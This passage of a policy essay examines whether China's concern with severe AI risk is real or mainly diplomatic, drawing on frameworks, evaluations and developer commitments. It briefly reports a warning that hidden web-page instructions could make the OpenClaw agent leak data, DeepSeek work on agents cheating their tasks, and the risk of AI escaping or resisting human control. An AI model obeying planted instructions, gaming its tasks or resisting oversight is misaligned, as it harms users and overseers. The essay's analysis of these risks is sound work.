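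The association's English name puts safety first, while its Chinese name describes a "network" for research on AI "development and safety". This is a small example of what the strategic reading would predict, that the body looks more safety-minded to foreigners than to people at home. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) also presents the association as a way for China to join the institutes that had left it out. In *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) nevertheless call its creation a pivotal moment, though they expect serious obstacles at home.

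The association soon gave severe risks a more prominent platform in China. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about AI's misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Concordia AI's *Special Edition*). Because the conference had many foreign guests, the session is weaker evidence of domestic concern than rules for testing would have been.

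In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT accepted that highly capable AI might escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Companies join its 2026 evaluations by registering, as ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part.

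Officials reacted faster to dangers they could already see. When the agent program OpenClaw became popular in China in early 2026, CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on a web page could make it leak data. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, issued its own guide, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual". Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the manual reached a million views on a social network. The government had no foreign audience to impress when it warned its own citizens that an AI system might act against its user's wishes, although none of these warnings concerned human extinction.

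### What Chinese developers do

Chinese companies have promised more than they have published. Early in 2025, Concordia AI (2025) reported that 17 of them had endorsed a set of AI safety commitments. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and America. Zhipu had gone further in Seoul, where it promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit.

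There is little sign that Zhipu kept this promise. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with such frameworks, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates but none from mainland China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American nonprofit, compared risk governance at eight developers and cited a framework for each of the five American companies but none for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, as Zhipu now calls itself. A company can test its models without publishing a policy, but outsiders then cannot know which results would stop a release.

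Chinese research on severe risks comes largely from universities and state-backed laboratories. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted almost 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety in the six months to spring 2024, many of them from 11 groups. Shanghai AI Laboratory later worked with Concordia AI on a framework that requires tests for extreme dangers before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The commentary also describes an American executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government early access to new models. Beijing had not imposed a legal duty to test for severe risks, but neither had Washington, so the lack of one is weak evidence that Beijing's concern is insincere.

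Chinese AI developers began to change their practices in 2026. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that in August Z.ai postponed releasing the weights of its GLM-5.3 model, the files that let others run and modify it, because of the risk of cyberattacks. Z.ai did this even though free downloads are how Chinese developers win users abroad. Concordia AI's briefings that autumn also covered a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and work at DeepSeek to stop agents from cheating on their tasks. In May, however, Concordia AI had reported from its own monitoring that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

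### Real change or mainly diplomacy

Sheehan wrote in 2024 that there was "mounting evidence" that China shared Western scientists' worries, though he could not say which risks its leaders had in mind. The later frameworks partly show which ones. Concordia AI has compiled a record of papers, standards and official warnings that supports his view, and in September 2026 it reported that the regulator had flagged both loss of control and AI's biological risks. Concordia AI has a stake in the subject because it advises on safety and works with some of the institutions it describes. But it also publishes results that embarrass developers, and most of the government texts it cites are public.

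The sceptics' best evidence is in Chinese law. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues found in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) that Chinese laboratories tended to treat safety as compliance and that regulators still concentrated on content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals limit what scientists and companies can do, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe" by the standards of freer societies. Sheehan and Singer concede much of this, finding that control of politically sensitive content had driven China's binding AI rules, that development still outweighed safety in practice, and that Chinese testing for frontier risks lagged behind American work.

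These objections show that severe risk is a low priority in Chinese policy, but not that officials feigned concern for a foreign audience. A pretence would not have required them to produce three increasingly technical frameworks, warn about Chinese companies' own open models or include instructions for emergency shutdown. Lu's simpler explanation of the timing is that Chinese leaders considered the safety of the most powerful models a distant problem while their own companies lagged, and took it more seriously as those companies caught up. This would also explain why the domestic texts became most specific in 2025 and 2026, when the Western-led summits had largely dropped the subject and China had little to gain from copying their old language.

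China's actions since the frameworks appeared give the optimists less support. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn guidance into binding standards faster than the United States would. China did so for content labels within a year, but two years after the first framework it had no comparable rule on weapons misuse or loss of control. Tests for these dangers are harder to write than a labeling requirement, which explains some of the delay. The rules now emerging for AI agents could narrow the gap if they require companies to test whether a system resists human control as well as whether it produces forbidden content.

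In October 2026 China introduced new export controls on AI, which Concordia AI did not expect to end the release of open models. The controls will be difficult to interpret because, as Arcesati had noted before they appeared, limits on foreign access could reflect fear of unsafe models or fear of losing Chinese know-how. A restriction that also applied to users inside China would be much better evidence of concern about safety.
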